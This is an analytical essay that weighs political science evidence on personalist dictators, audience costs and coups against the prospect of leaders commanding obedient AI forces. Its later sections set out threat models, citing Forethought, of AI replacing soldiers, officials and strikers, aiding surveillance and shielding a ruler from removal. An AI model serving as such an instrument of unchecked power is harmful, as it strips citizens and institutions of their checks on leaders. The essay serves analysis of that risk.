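These models assume that an unchecked leader escapes many of the consequences of war. Weeks found that only 12.5 percent of real personalist rulers who lost wars lost office within two years. Saddam is the clearest example. His eight-year war with Iran gained him almost nothing, yet he remained firmly in power. Two years after it ended, he invaded Kuwait, and he lost that war and still kept power.

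The figure comes from very few cases because personalist rulers have lost few wars, so one more overthrow would change it noticeably. It also includes only rulers who chose to fight or had a war forced on them. A ruler who expected his officers to kill him after a defeat might have avoided war altogether and so would not be counted.

Galtieri's fellow generals removed him days after Argentina's defeat in the Falklands. In 1986 a military court sentenced him to twelve years in prison for mishandling the war, though a later president pardoned him. He answered to other officers, and they punished him as Weeks's theory would predict, but the prospect of punishment had not kept him from starting the war.

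Punishment also varies in severity. An elected leader who loses office usually returns to private life, while a fallen dictator may face exile, prison or death. A small chance of a terrible fate can frighten a leader as much as a large chance of a mild one. For example, a 12.5 percent chance of a loss worth 80 to a leader has the same expected loss, 10, as a 50 percent chance of a loss worth 20. Weeks's figure measures only how often rulers lost office, so it can't show by itself that personalist rulers have less to fear.

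Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, reach a conclusion that conflicts with the usual argument. In their model, a leader is more willing to make concessions when the outcome of a dispute has little effect on his hold on power, and when losing power would not be so bad for him. Both tend to be true of democratic leaders. A dictator may fight because giving up territory could weaken him at home, and the consequences of losing power would be severe. Debs and Goemans report that their theory correctly predicts which kinds of non-democracy are most involved in wars.

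Tangerås (2009), in *Democracy, Autocracy and the Likelihood of International Conflict*, assumes almost the reverse. In his model, voters can credibly punish a leader for a bad war, while nobody can do so in an autocracy. Democratic leaders therefore choose their wars more carefully and win more of those they start. Both models imply that democracies rarely fight each other, so the rarity of such wars doesn't show which model is right. If Tangerås is right, obedient AI that made a leader completely secure would remove his main reason for caution. If Debs and Goemans are right, it could make him more willing to compromise, because he would no longer fear that a concession might cost him his life.

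Even if obedient AI made a leader completely secure at home, he would still have to fear losing a war so badly that a foreign army reached his capital. Tanzanian troops drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979 after he had attacked their country, and an American-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein in 2003.

### Whose support a ruler needs

Selectorate theory is another explanation of why some leaders survive defeat. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support he needs. In Jackson and Morelli's summary of the version that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published in 2003, a democratic leader needs a large coalition, which is expensive to keep satisfied, so losing a war hurts him more and he is less inclined to risk one.

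The reason is how leaders reward their supporters. A president can't give private favours to millions of voters, so he has to offer something they all share, such as prosperity or military success. A dictator who depends on a few hundred people can reward them with money, jobs and licences. If he loses a war but keeps rewarding them, they have little reason to abandon him, and they may fear that his successor would leave them out.

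Weeks objects that selectorate theory groups together dictatorships that treat their leaders very differently. The Soviet Union after Stalin had a small winning coalition drawn from a very large selectorate, which should have made supporters especially loyal. Yet Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964. They owed their positions to the party rather than to him and could expect to keep them after he fell. The people around a personalist ruler usually have no such security, because he appointed them and may have implicated them in his crimes.

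The statistics support Weeks on this point. Selectorate theory predicts that a party regime will be more warlike than a democracy because its winning coalition is small. In her estimates it is less warlike, and bosses start far more disputes than party regimes do. The size of the coalition seems to matter less than whether its members need the leader. That is also the more useful question about obedient AI. A president with AI forces might still have thousands of supporters in government, but they would be no check on him if none could keep a job without his approval.

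### When the audience punishes retreat

People who can remove a leader don't always want peace. They can also punish a leader for backing down from a threat, and these "audience costs" give an accountable leader a reason to keep going that an unaccountable one doesn't have.

The first illustration can include both kinds of punishment. Suppose the leader's supporters would inflict a loss of D on him for defeat and a loss of R for settling. He has an even chance of defeat, so his minimum becomes

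50 − 10k + b + R − D/2.

A leader who feels the full cost of war and gains nothing privately from it has a minimum of 40. If his supporters punish only defeat, and D is 20, his minimum falls to 30, so he will accept a worse deal than his country would want. Jackson and Morelli allow for this too, since a politician who fears losing office over a lost war can have a bias below 1. If the leader's supporters instead punish only retreat, and R is 25, his minimum rises to 65 and there is no deal.

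Freeing a leader from punishment for both defeat and retreat makes him more willing to fight only if he had been more worried about being punished for defeat. That depends on his chances of winning. A leader who is 90 percent sure of winning sees only a 10 percent chance of being punished for defeat, so that threat hardly restrains him, but he would face the full punishment for retreat if he backed down. Accountability should therefore restrain leaders most from wars they might well lose, and it could push the leader of a much stronger country towards war.

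The Falklands War shows both pressures. Most accounts agree that the junta did not expect Britain to fight for the islands, so the risk of defeat must have seemed small. People protested against the regime in Buenos Aires three days before Argentine troops landed on 2 April 1982, and crowds gathered there to cheer it afterwards. Once the British fleet had sailed, Galtieri could not withdraw without disappointing both the public and his fellow officers. In Britain, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher's foreign secretary resigned within days of the landing, and her government might not have survived if she had accepted the loss of the islands. Both leaders could be punished at home, which gave them a strong reason not to back down.

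Audience costs, the penalties leaders face for backing down, are hard to measure because a leader who expects a heavy one won't back down, so nobody sees it. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to infer them from the behaviour of 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007. In their model, each country chooses each month between peace, a threat and an attack, and incurs its audience cost if it backs down while its opponent keeps up the dispute. They looked for the costs that best explained what the countries did.

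As Weeks had predicted, personalist rulers and the rulers she calls bosses had smaller audience costs than democracies. Among highly autocratic countries, those with no formal way of removing the leader had the smallest. Democracies with a dangerous rival, such as South Korea, had smaller audience costs than other democracies, perhaps because their voters care more about survival than about consistency.

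In a further calculation, a small increase in one country's audience costs made that country more likely to start a dispute in 81 percent of cases, because it knew that it would have to stand firm and that its opponent knew this too. But in 84 percent of cases the opponent became less likely to start one, and in 65 percent the pair spent more time at peace in the long run. When both countries' audience costs rose, peace became more common in 80 percent of pairs.

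Caltech, Gibilisco's university, presented the study as evidence that autocrats are probably not the leaders most likely to start wars, which goes further than the results do. The calculation changes one feature of a country while holding the rest of the model fixed, but actual democracies and dictatorships differ in many other ways. The estimated costs also reflect anything that makes a country reluctant to back down, including national pride, so they don't directly measure how easily insiders can punish a leader. Most importantly, the study covers punishment for retreat but not for defeat, on which Weeks's argument mainly depends.

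Even so, the results complicate the inference from dictators to leaders with obedient AI. Applied in reverse, they suggest that a leader who lost some of his audience costs would usually start fewer disputes and back down more often, but his rivals would challenge him more often and there would still be less peace overall. Part of the effect of freeing a leader from punishment might therefore be on how other countries act toward him.

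Research on voters suggests that they can put strong pressure on a leader not to back down. Robert Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, a study of how Americans judge their presidents, found that a president can raise his own audience costs so high that he has an incentive to fight a war he won't win. These incentives differ between presidents of different parties. In theory, voters who want good results should be more selective about when they punish. *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* uses a formal model to show that citizens should always punish a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down, even if they care nothing for consistency. Whether they should punish a leader for choosing to back down rather than go to war depends on what the war would cost and on the situation they would otherwise be left with.

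### Threats that nobody believes

Audience costs help a leader by making his threats believable. If a rival knows that voters or officers will punish him for backing down, it can take his public warning seriously and settle. A leader who can retreat without punishment is harder to believe. Weeks's 2008 article on audience costs found that most autocracies signalled their resolve about as well as democracies, but that personalist regimes were among the exceptions.

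Fearon lists the ways a leader who is perfectly secure at home can still convince a rival when words would not. Such a leader can stake his international reputation, pay for an expensive mobilisation or fight a limited engagement. But moving troops is riskier than making a speech, and a limited fight is already a use of force.

Saddam faced this difficulty in July 1990. He accused Kuwait of harming Iraq's economy by producing too much oil, demanded money, and moved troops to the border. Many officials in Kuwait and Washington thought he was bluffing to get a better deal. He invaded on 2 August. Despite his record of aggression, the build-up was equally consistent with a bluff, because no one at home would have punished him for withdrawing the troops. If this problem is common, it should affect how violent a personalist ruler's disputes become more than how many he starts, since a threat alone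 counts as a dispute.

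## Is the cause the missing checks, or the kind of person who becomes a dictator?

Both probably matter, though nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes. Research on revolutions and on leaders' earlier lives suggests that unusually aggressive people are more likely to become personalist dictators, and that the lack of checks then lets them act as they like. To separate the effect of the checks, researchers would have to compare how the same rulers behaved when colleagues could remove them and after nobody could.

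The answer determines how far the evidence about dictators applies to other leaders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we observe five party leaders and five personalist rulers for ten years each. The party leaders start 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 disputes, an average of 0.6. The personalist rulers start 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6, an average of 2.

Two explanations fit these numbers equally well. The ten leaders might have similar temperaments, so that the party leaders would also start 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6 disputes if their colleagues didn't hold them back. Or parties might promote cautious people, who would start at most one dispute each however free they were. If the party leaders had AI forces that protected them from their colleagues, their average number of disputes would more than triple under the first explanation and stay the same under the second.

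### Weeks's two causes

In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks argues that both the lack of restraint and the kind of person who reaches personal rule matter. A man who takes sole control of a state has usually beaten his rivals, often by jailing or killing them. That contest favours ambitious people who have learned that violence works. In 1959, Saddam took part in an attempt to assassinate Iraq's prime minister. Twenty years later, within days of becoming president, he had guards lead dozens of supposed traitors out of a filmed party meeting.

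The two causes overlap, because the insiders who can punish a leader are often the ones who chose him. A party committee can refuse to promote a reckless candidate, and it can remove one it promoted by mistake, as Khrushchev's colleagues did. An elected leader with obedient AI would have been screened in a similar way, but nobody could correct the choice afterwards if it was a mistake.

Weeks's results for juntas suggest that fear of punishment doesn't fully explain which regimes start disputes. In the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, Downes points out that junta leaders in Weeks's data lose office after a lost war about as often as leaders of democracies and party regimes do. Yet juntas' odds of starting a dispute are more than two and a half times those of party regimes. If leaders in both systems face similar punishment for defeat, something else must account for the gap, perhaps officers'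 greater trust in force or the dangerous neighbourhoods where they tend to take power.

Removing the audience also seems to matter more for civilian leaders than for military ones, since the gap between bosses and party regimes is far wider than the gap between strongmen and juntas. This may be because the officers around a junta's leader already share his view of force, so sidelining them gives him little more freedom to act. If so, the effect of obedient AI on a leader's conduct would depend on how much the people it replaced had disagreed with him.

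### Revolutions that end in one-man rule

Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, came closer to separating the two causes. Scholars broadly agree that countries are especially likely to get into military conflicts soon after a revolution. Earlier researchers had mainly explained this by the international system. A revolution can alarm neighbouring governments, for example, or make the country look too weak to defend itself. Colgan and Weeks instead studied the kind of government the revolution left behind.

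Earlier research showed that revolutions tend to bring particularly aggressive leaders to power. Revolutions also often produce personalist dictatorships. "Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict" found that revolutions that ended this way were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than revolutions that ended in other forms of government.

This comparison is useful because every country in it has been through a revolution. Mao's China and North Vietnam, for instance, both came out of communist revolutions, but Weeks classes Mao as a personalist ruler and North Vietnam as a party regime. If revolutions were dangerous only because of the leaders they bring to power, it shouldn't matter much whether the new leader had to answer to a party. Colgan and Weeks found that it did matter, which is evidence that checks have an effect of their own.

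But the comparison controls only for how leaders came to power, not for what kind of people they were. A revolutionary movement usually has several contenders for the leadership, and one who ends up ruling alone is likely to be more ambitious and ruthless than one who keeps sharing power. Whether a revolution ends in a personalist dictatorship therefore depends partly on who led it. Revolutions also differ in their circumstances. One that faces a foreign invasion may be more likely both to rally behind one man and to keep fighting.

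Colgan and Weeks describe the two causes as working together. In their account, personalist institutions are dangerous because they empower and entrench leaders who want to change the international order and tolerate high risks. This implies that removing the checks has a large effect on a leader with such aims and a small one on a leader without them, so simply adding the two effects together would be misleading.

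### What leaders did before they took office

Another way to study the person is to look at the leader's life before he came to power. Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam did this in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (2014), using data on more than 2,500 heads of state between 1875 and 2004. They found that the leaders most likely to start militarised disputes and wars were former rebels and those who had served in the military without seeing combat.

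The finding about rebels supports a selection effect. People who have won power by force seem readier to use it abroad, as Weeks's account of how leaders gain personal rule would predict. The finding about soldiers suggests that military training alone makes a leader readier to fight, and that combat experience may offset this. Weeks's split between bosses and strongmen would hide this difference, because it puts every ruler with a military background in the same group.

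A leader's background is useful evidence because it was fixed before he took office. A war in his fifth year can change how much power he holds, but not whether he was a rebel in his twenties. But leaders don't acquire their backgrounds at random. Former rebels come to power in countries that have had rebellions, and these countries often have unsettled borders and hostile neighbours. Some of the effect that seems to come from a rebel's character may therefore come from the country he governs.

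Personality also matters among rulers who are all unchecked. *Personalist dictators and the choice of military intervention in civil conflicts*, a doctoral thesis, estimated the personality traits of twenty dictators from 1,580 documents, about 386,000 words, dating from 1990 to 2009. It found that a dictator's openness to advice and information, combined with his country's military capabilities, helped explain whether he sent weapons or troops into a civil war abroad. Its main case is Hugo Chávez of Venezuela and his support for the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army. By the thesis's definition, none of these men had effective checks, so missing checks can't explain the differences between them. The sample is small, though, and dictators' speeches may reflect their speechwriters and intended audience as much as their own personalities.

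### When the regime and the leader change together

Weeks's fixed-effects analysis doesn't settle the question, because it removes the lasting features of each pair of states but not the differences between leaders. The estimates depend on countries that changed their type of regime, and a new regime usually comes with a new ruler. When Raúl Alfonsín's elected government replaced Argentina's junta in December 1983, voters regained the power to punish their president. But the new president had also opposed the Falklands War, and Argentina had just lost it. Any of these changes could explain why Argentina became less violent towards Britain.

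The most useful cases are leaders who gained power over time. In March 1975 Saddam, then Iraq's vice-president, negotiated the Algiers Agreement with the Shah of Iran. It gave Iran half of a disputed waterway, the Shatt al-Arab. Saddam became president in July 1979 and immediately purged the party leadership. In September 1980 he renounced the agreement and invaded Iran. He made a large concession while he had a president above him and party colleagues around him, and he went to war soon after he had neither.

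Changes in Iran between 1975 and 1980 weaken this evidence for missing checks. In 1975 Iran had a powerful army and American support. By 1980 a revolution had overthrown the Shah and left the army in disorder, and the new government was calling on Iraqis to rise against Saddam. Any ruler in Baghdad might have seen both a threat and an opportunity.

Goemans raises this problem in the roundtable. He notes that Weeks's theory contains no factors that vary over time, so it can't explain why a regime went to war in 1938 and not in 1933. To show that the type of regime mattered, she would have to show that a different regime in the same situation in 1938 would not have gone to war. For Iraq, the question is whether the party leadership of 1978 would have invaded Iran in 1980, and historians can only guess.

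Alex Weisiger, another reviewer, raised the possibility that something outside the theory, such as communist ideology, explains the pattern. Many party regimes of the period were communist, and so belonged to an alliance that could discourage its members from fighting on their own. For example, the Soviet Union could restrain Poland even if Polish leaders did not fear their own central committee.

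### Conflict may come before personal rule

Causation could also run the other way, with conflict helping a ruler free himself from his colleagues. *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues that the outbreak of a civil conflict is a temporary shock that changes what a dictator's elite allies want and can do, which lets him concentrate power. For example, allies who fear the rebels more than they fear the ruler may accept emergency powers that they would have resisted before.

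The evidence is mixed. Across dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010, rulers quickly concentrated power after their allies tried and failed to overthrow them, but the outbreak of a civil war had no such effect. That would make sense if a failed coup exposes and weakens the plotters, while a civil war makes the ruler need his generals more. The two results may also differ because researchers measure personal power in different ways.

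Civil wars often lead to international disputes, because rebels shelter across borders and neighbours back one side. If civil wars also help rulers escape their colleagues' control, a country will tend to become personalist and to have more foreign disputes at about the same time. A statistical model that leaves out civil war will then overstate how much personal rule causes disputes.

A foreign war can have a similar effect, as it did in North Korea. When Kim Il-sung attacked the South in June 1950, he still shared power with several communist factions. After the war he blamed its failures partly on the leaders of one faction, communists from the South, and put them on trial as spies. By 1960 he dominated the country far more completely than he had in 1950. Anyone who classifies the 1950 regime by what it later became will attribute the war to a personalist dictator, even though Kim was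 less dominant when he started it.

Reverse causation would inflate Weeks's estimates, but it doesn't have to explain all of her finding. Saddam had removed his rivals before he invaded Iran, and a ruler who becomes personalist during one conflict may then start others because nobody can stop him. How much the estimates are inflated depends on how often rulers concentrated power before the conflict began. Yearly regime labels can't show the order when both happened in the same year.

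### Purges and crises

The way Weeks measures personal rule adds to the difficulty. Several of the eight questions in her index, taken from Geddes's earlier work, concern things that rulers tend to do in emergencies. These include whether the ruler has murdered, imprisoned or exiled dissenting officers, and whether he has disrupted the normal military hierarchy or created new forces loyal to him personally. A leader who fears a coup during a border crisis might well do both.

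If a regime has three yes answers out of eight and its ruler jails some officers and sets up a presidential guard during a crisis, it now has five. That is more than half, so Weeks's rule classes it as personalist, and any dispute he starts in the following months will count towards the personalist total. Few regimes are this close to the threshold, so the problem probably affects only a small part of the data. But rulers who change category disproportionately influence the fixed-effects estimates, because those estimates depend on such changes.

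Some leaders may both purge and fight because they are in danger. Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans argue that a high threat of removal at home can make war a rational gamble. A ruler who already expects to be overthrown and punished has little more to lose from a defeat, while a victory might save him. A frightened ruler could purge his officers and attack a neighbour in the same year without either act causing the other. The cause of the war would then be his insecurity, which is nearly the opposite of the freedom from punishment that Weeks describes.

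### Do democracies pick the fights?

A personalist regime might also have more disputes because of how other states treat it. Macdonald (2025), in *A new book asks*, describes *Why Democracies Fight Dictators* by Madison Schramm, a political scientist at the University of Toronto. Using a statistical analysis and two case studies, Schramm finds that liberal democracies are more likely to attack authoritarian regimes they see as personalist, even though such regimes are not more likely to attack them.

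Schramm's explanation is psychological. People tend to blame individuals for bad outcomes more readily than they blame groups, and they give more weight to information about a person than to abstract information. A regime identified with one famous leader therefore attracts more hostility than one run by a committee whose members few foreigners could name. She adds that since the Second World War, democracies have defined themselves partly against dictators, with Hitler as the model. She thinks that leaders who view a personalist regime as a threat to their existence respond with anger more than fear, and anger tends to make people more willing to take risks, while fear makes them avoid risks.

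Her cases are the Suez crisis of 1956, when British and American leaders fixated on Nasser's personal traits, and the Gulf War of 1991, after which American leaders remained preoccupied with removing Saddam until they invaded Iraq in 2003. Both dictators had made the first move, Nasser by nationalising the Suez Canal and Saddam by invading Kuwait. But only the invasion of Kuwait was an act of war, and in 1956 Britain, France and Israel were the ones who attacked.

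Schramm's result conflicts with that of Reiter and Stam, who found that personalist regimes challenged democracies and not the reverse. This may be because Reiter and Stam studied who started militarised disputes, which include threats, while Schramm looks at attacks by liberal democracies on regimes they view as personalist. A dictator could make more threats and still be the one who gets attacked.

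Even if Schramm is right, her finding wouldn't directly inflate Weeks's estimates, because Weeks counts only the disputes that a state itself starts, so a British attack on Egypt counts as Britain's. The indirect effect could still be large if rulers who expect an attack strike first. Circularity is also a risk, because researchers classify regimes using the work of foreign journalists and scholars, who wrote far more about Saddam's personal power than about that of dictators who caused no trouble abroad.

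### The quiet dictators

Not every unchecked ruler is warlike. Weeks codes Francisco Franco of Spain, António de Oliveira Salazar of Portugal and Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay as personalist rulers. Together they held power for more than a hundred years, and none started a war against another state after 1945.

Franco does not fit well with the idea that leaders who take power violently become aggressors abroad. He came to power through a civil war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. In 1940 he offered to enter the Second World War on Hitler's side in return for French territory in North Africa, but Hitler would not agree to his terms. Spain was poor and exhausted, and Franco stayed out of the war, apart from sending volunteers to fight the Soviet Union. He later wanted Gibraltar back from Britain, but he closed the border in 1969 rather than attack. He seems to have wanted more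 territory, but he was careful about what he risked to get it.

Salazar was an economics professor when military officers made him finance minister in 1928. He was cautious towards other European states and kept Portugal neutral in the Second World War, but he fought long wars against independence movements in Angola, Guinea and Mozambique. Studies of disputes between states leave these wars out because the movements were not states, so his regime looks more peaceful in the data than it was for the people it ruled. He was also reckless with other people's lives once at war. When India invaded the Portuguese territory of Goa in 1961, he ordered his forces there to fight to the death, but the governor surrendered.

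Stroessner, a general who took power in a coup in 1954, had little opportunity to fight wars abroad. Paraguay is landlocked, and its two largest neighbours, Argentina and Brazil, were many times stronger. He used his forces against opponents at home. Franco and Stroessner had both fought in wars as young officers, which fits Horowitz and Stam's finding that leaders with military service but no combat are more dangerous. But Idi Amin had also seen combat, in the British colonial army in Kenya, and he attacked Tanzania.

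These cases suggest that removing restraints on leaders makes their behaviour more varied as well as more aggressive on average. In the invented example above, a party limit of one dispute per leader would have restrained only two of the five rulers, because the other three wanted no more than one. Nobody can start fewer than zero disputes, so the extra variation among unchecked rulers is nearly all towards more disputes. A few very aggressive rulers can therefore triple a group's average even when most of the group are no more aggressive than party leaders.

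The average is therefore a poor guide to any one leader. A forecaster assessing a president who would soon have obedient forces and nobody to answer to would want to know whether he had territorial claims, a weaker neighbour and a record of using violence. But a typical president's good behaviour would do little to reassure a country that expected several presidents to hold these powers in turn, because one leader like Saddam would be enough to start a war.

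### A study that would separate the causes

A better study would follow rulers instead of countries. It would use yearly scores like Wright's to compare how each ruler treated the same rivals before and after he escaped his colleagues' control. His upbringing and his record as a rebel or soldier would be the same in both periods, so they couldn't explain a change. The score would have to leave out purges and new guard units, or date them precisely, so that measures taken during a crisis weren't mistaken for its cause.

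The study would also need rulers who gained power for reasons unrelated to foreign affairs. A powerful rival's death from illness would be ideal, because it weakens the check on the leader without changing what his neighbours are doing. A coup that narrowly fails is more common and partly a matter of luck, but it also frightens the ruler, and he may lose his best officers. Researchers would therefore have to test whether the two kinds of event had similar effects.

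The opposite comparison keeps the institutions the same and changes the leader. In Portugal, for example, Salazar became incapacitated in 1968, and Marcelo Caetano took over much the same regime. He continued Salazar's wars in Africa until officers overthrew him in 1974. With enough successions caused by illness or accident, we could see how much conduct varies with the leader when the checks stay the same.

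Such a study might be too small to give a clear answer. Suppose a typical ruler starts one dispute per decade under constraints and two without them. If disputes occur independently, researchers would need about 24 rulers, each observed for a decade under each condition, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. To detect an increase from 1 to only 1.4, they would need about 120. Disputes tend to come in clusters, which would raise both numbers. Few dictators have governed for a decade under real constraints and then another without them, so the study could probably detect a doubling but would easily miss a smaller effect.

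## Would obedient AI free a leader from the people who can remove him?

AI systems would probably free a leader from the people who can remove him if they obeyed him personally and did most of the work that armed people now do for him. Insiders can remove a leader because soldiers and guards side with them or stand aside, and forces that obeyed only the leader would do neither. But automating his forces would not in itself give a party leader control over appointments, the succession or the ruling committee. He would still not count as a personalist ruler by Weeks's index, even if his colleagues could no longer enforce a decision against him.

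### A leader who needs nobody

Forethought's argument about AI and coups begins with the point that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers hold military power, officials hold government power and workers hold economic power, so a ruler needs many people to cooperate and has to keep earning their loyalty. Sufficiently advanced AI would make it technically feasible to replace those people with systems loyal to one person or a small group.

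A ruler could use AI to replace more than his army. People who help him to power can turn against him later, and Forethought argues that he could eventually replace even his closest allies with AI systems. Strikes and civil disobedience might also fail if AI did the strikers' jobs. In March 1920 rebel troops took Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as head of the German government. Civil servants refused to work for him, the unions called a general strike, and he gave up within days. On Forethought's argument, he might have been able to govern with troops and an AI workforce.

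Forethought's 2026 piece *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* applies the argument to governments in which nobody attempts a coup. Some checks on a government depend on officials and soldiers who refuse or delay plainly unlawful orders, as several South Korean commanders did in the constitutional crisis of 2024. The size of a bureaucracy also slows a leader down, and AI could remove that delay. Outsiders are badly placed to make up for the loss of these checks, because contracts often forbid AI companies to keep data on how a government uses their systems, and legislatures often lack the access and expertise to find out for themselves.

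The same reasoning applies to war. A leader who needs the support of the people who would bear a war's losses cannot ignore those losses completely. Nuclear war would appal nearly everyone whose support he depends on, which gives him a reason to avoid one beyond his own survival. That reason would weaken if a dictator came to expect that he could rule without human support, or if an elected leader stopped expecting voters to decide his future. How much this would weaken his restraint is uncertain, because starting a nuclear war would still put him in danger.

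Forethought's argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons design and persuasion, and that can control robots able to do a soldier's job. In 2025 Forethought acknowledged broad disagreement about whether and when such AI would arrive, though many researchers and industry leaders thought five or ten years plausible. It did not expect full automation to happen overnight. It also did not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, but it worries that safeguards would fail in a crisis, when a government facing war, a pandemic or unrest rushed systems into use with little scrutiny. Leaders also have legitimate authority, so designers cannot simply train AI systems to ignore them. Somebody has to decide what a system should do when a court and a president disagree about whether an order is legal.

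Nobody has yet had such systems, so the evidence for all this is reasoning and invented scenarios. Automation could even make a government easier to watch. Forethought pointed out in a 2026 piece that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they leave records that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. A party committee could use such records against its leader if it could get them and still had some way to act on what it found.

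### What insiders need to remove a leader

The insiders in Weeks's theory are a much smaller group than the whole society whose cooperation Forethought describes. To oust a leader, they need armed people to support them or at least stay neutral.

Khrushchev survived an attempt to remove him in June 1957, when a majority of the Presidium, the Soviet party's top committee, voted against him. He insisted that the larger Central Committee should decide, and Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister, helped bring its members to Moscow in military aircraft. They backed Khrushchev. The plotters who removed him in October 1964 included the head of the KGB, the security service, and he did not resist. A party committee made the decision both times, and the winning side also had the support of the people with weapons.

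If Khrushchev's guards and the KGB had obeyed only him in 1964, his colleagues could still have met and voted to remove him, but he could have ignored the vote and arrested everyone who supported it. He might not have done so. He may have left quietly because he accepted the party's decision, or because he could see that nobody would defend him. Obedient forces would have changed the outcome only in the second case.

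Armed forces can bring down a ruler by not defending him. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that a dictator's soldiers can be disloyal by staging a coup or by failing to defend him against an uprising or rebellion. Paine thinks dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact and so have little reason to save the ruler. Egypt's army let Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011, and its generals then governed the country themselves. A force loyal to Mubarak personally would have had no future of its own to protect by abandoning him.

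Insiders also have to find one another before they can act, and many dictators already use informers to prevent this. Forethought expects AI to make surveillance and the targeting of opponents much cheaper. A leader could therefore gain a good deal of protection even from AI that controlled no weapons, because colleagues who were afraid to speak to each other could not organise a vote to remove him.

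Automated forces would weaken the officers in a junta more directly than they would weaken party officials. An officer's influence over the leader comes from the units he commands, and a general whose division consisted of machines that obeyed someone else would have little more influence than an adviser. Party officials also have rules, committees and networks of people who owe them their jobs. Yet in Weeks's data, the loss of an audience that could remove the leader seemed to matter much less for military leaders than for civilian ones. If that carries over, obedient forces would free military leaders most easily but change their conduct least.

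Every personalist ruler so far has depended on armed people. Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II* cites the political scientist Theodore McLauchlin's conclusion that such rulers are especially prone to rebellions by parts of their own armies. Officers kept away from the capital and out of senior posts have little chance of organising a coup, but they can gradually build support elsewhere. Saddam had to frighten, pay or favour the men who guarded him. A leader with obedient AI would not need to do any of this, so he would be freer than any ruler in Weeks's data.

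That makes her estimates an uncertain guide to his behaviour. He might be more reckless than Saddam because he would face even fewer constraints. Or he might be calmer, because he would not share the fear of overthrow that Chiozza and Goemans think drives some rulers to gamble on war.

### Who guards the guards?

Forces strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. According to *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015), coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, but nearly 9 percent of all changes of leader worldwide between 1919 and 2004.

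A ruler can pay soldiers enough that they would rather keep him than replace him. NBER's *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* summarises a model by Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni in which an elite that builds a strong army to hold down the population must either make social and policy concessions to its soldiers or pay them "efficiency wages", high enough that they have something to lose by turning on their employer. Repression therefore costs the elite more than the army's ordinary running costs, and soldiers gain some influence over policy.

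Soldiers must also believe that the money will keep coming. In *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, Besley and Robinson (2010) model governments that know building a strong army now may affect the chance of a coup later. In their model, a ruler who cannot convincingly promise to keep paying a high enough wage does best to keep the army small, which avoids a coup but weakens his defence. McMahon and Slantchev object that a theory in which rulers always avoid coups cannot explain why coups happen.

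Another answer is to set armed forces against each other. Coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep presidential guards, militarised police and other forces outside the military's command, according to work by the political scientist Erica De Bruin presented in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*. But the people in these forces can be disloyal too. Officers of the Praetorian Guard, which protected Rome's emperors, helped kill Caligula in AD 41.

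McMahon and Slantchev's model shows that the dilemma is less severe than it looks, and when it arises. A ruler picks a general and gives him an army of strength m. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever holds power afterwards faces an outside threat of strength T. If the ruler's guards have a strength of 1 and the general is of average ability, a coup succeeds with probability m/(m + 1). The general's army defeats the outside threat with probability m/(m + T). His payoff while he serves the ruler is b, on a scale where 0 is death or prison and 1 is ruling the country. Attempting a coup reduces his payoff by c, whether or not it works.

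The general has to win once to keep his position if he is loyal, but twice to enjoy power if he rebels. Comparing what he can expect from each course shows that he stays loyal when

[m/(m + T)] × [m/(m + 1) − b] ≤ c.

A strong outside threat makes m/(m + T) small, which makes loyalty more attractive relative to a coup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that m is 4, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1. A coup would then succeed 80 percent of the time. If the outside threat, T, is 1, the army also defeats it 80 percent of the time, so loyalty is worth 0.32 to the general and a coup is worth 0.54. He rebels. If T is 16, the army defeats the threat only 20 percent of the time. Loyalty is now worth 0.08 and a coup 0.06, so he stays loyal, because even if he seized the country he would probably lose it to the outside threat.

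McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always find a mix of rewards and restrictions that keeps his general loyal. He can lose that loyalty when the general knows more about the threat than he does, which is common because assessing threats is part of a general's job. In the example, a ruler who believes the threat is 16 will give the general an army of 4, and a general who knows the threat is only 1 will use that army against him. To keep the general loyal even if the threat is only 1, the ruler could give him an army of no more than about 1.35. If the threat then turned out to be 16, that army would defeat it only 8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for an army of 4.

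Obedient forces would remove this dilemma because they would not weigh loyalty against a coup. The ruler could make them as strong as he could afford without worrying that they would turn on him. He could also stop using money and concessions to keep officers loyal. The effect on his conduct would depend on what those officers had wanted, since those who had kept the country out of a war and those who had pressed for one would both lose their influence. Obedient forces also would not start fights without the leader's orders, as the Kwantung Army did in Manchuria in 1931.

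The model may also explain why officers tend to act against a leader after a war rather than during it. Whoever takes over while a dangerous enemy is still fighting has to face that enemy. Galtieri lost power only after the fighting was over, when his office was worth having again. If leaders are vulnerable mainly after a war, obedient forces would protect them just when Weeks's theory predicts they will be punished for a defeat.

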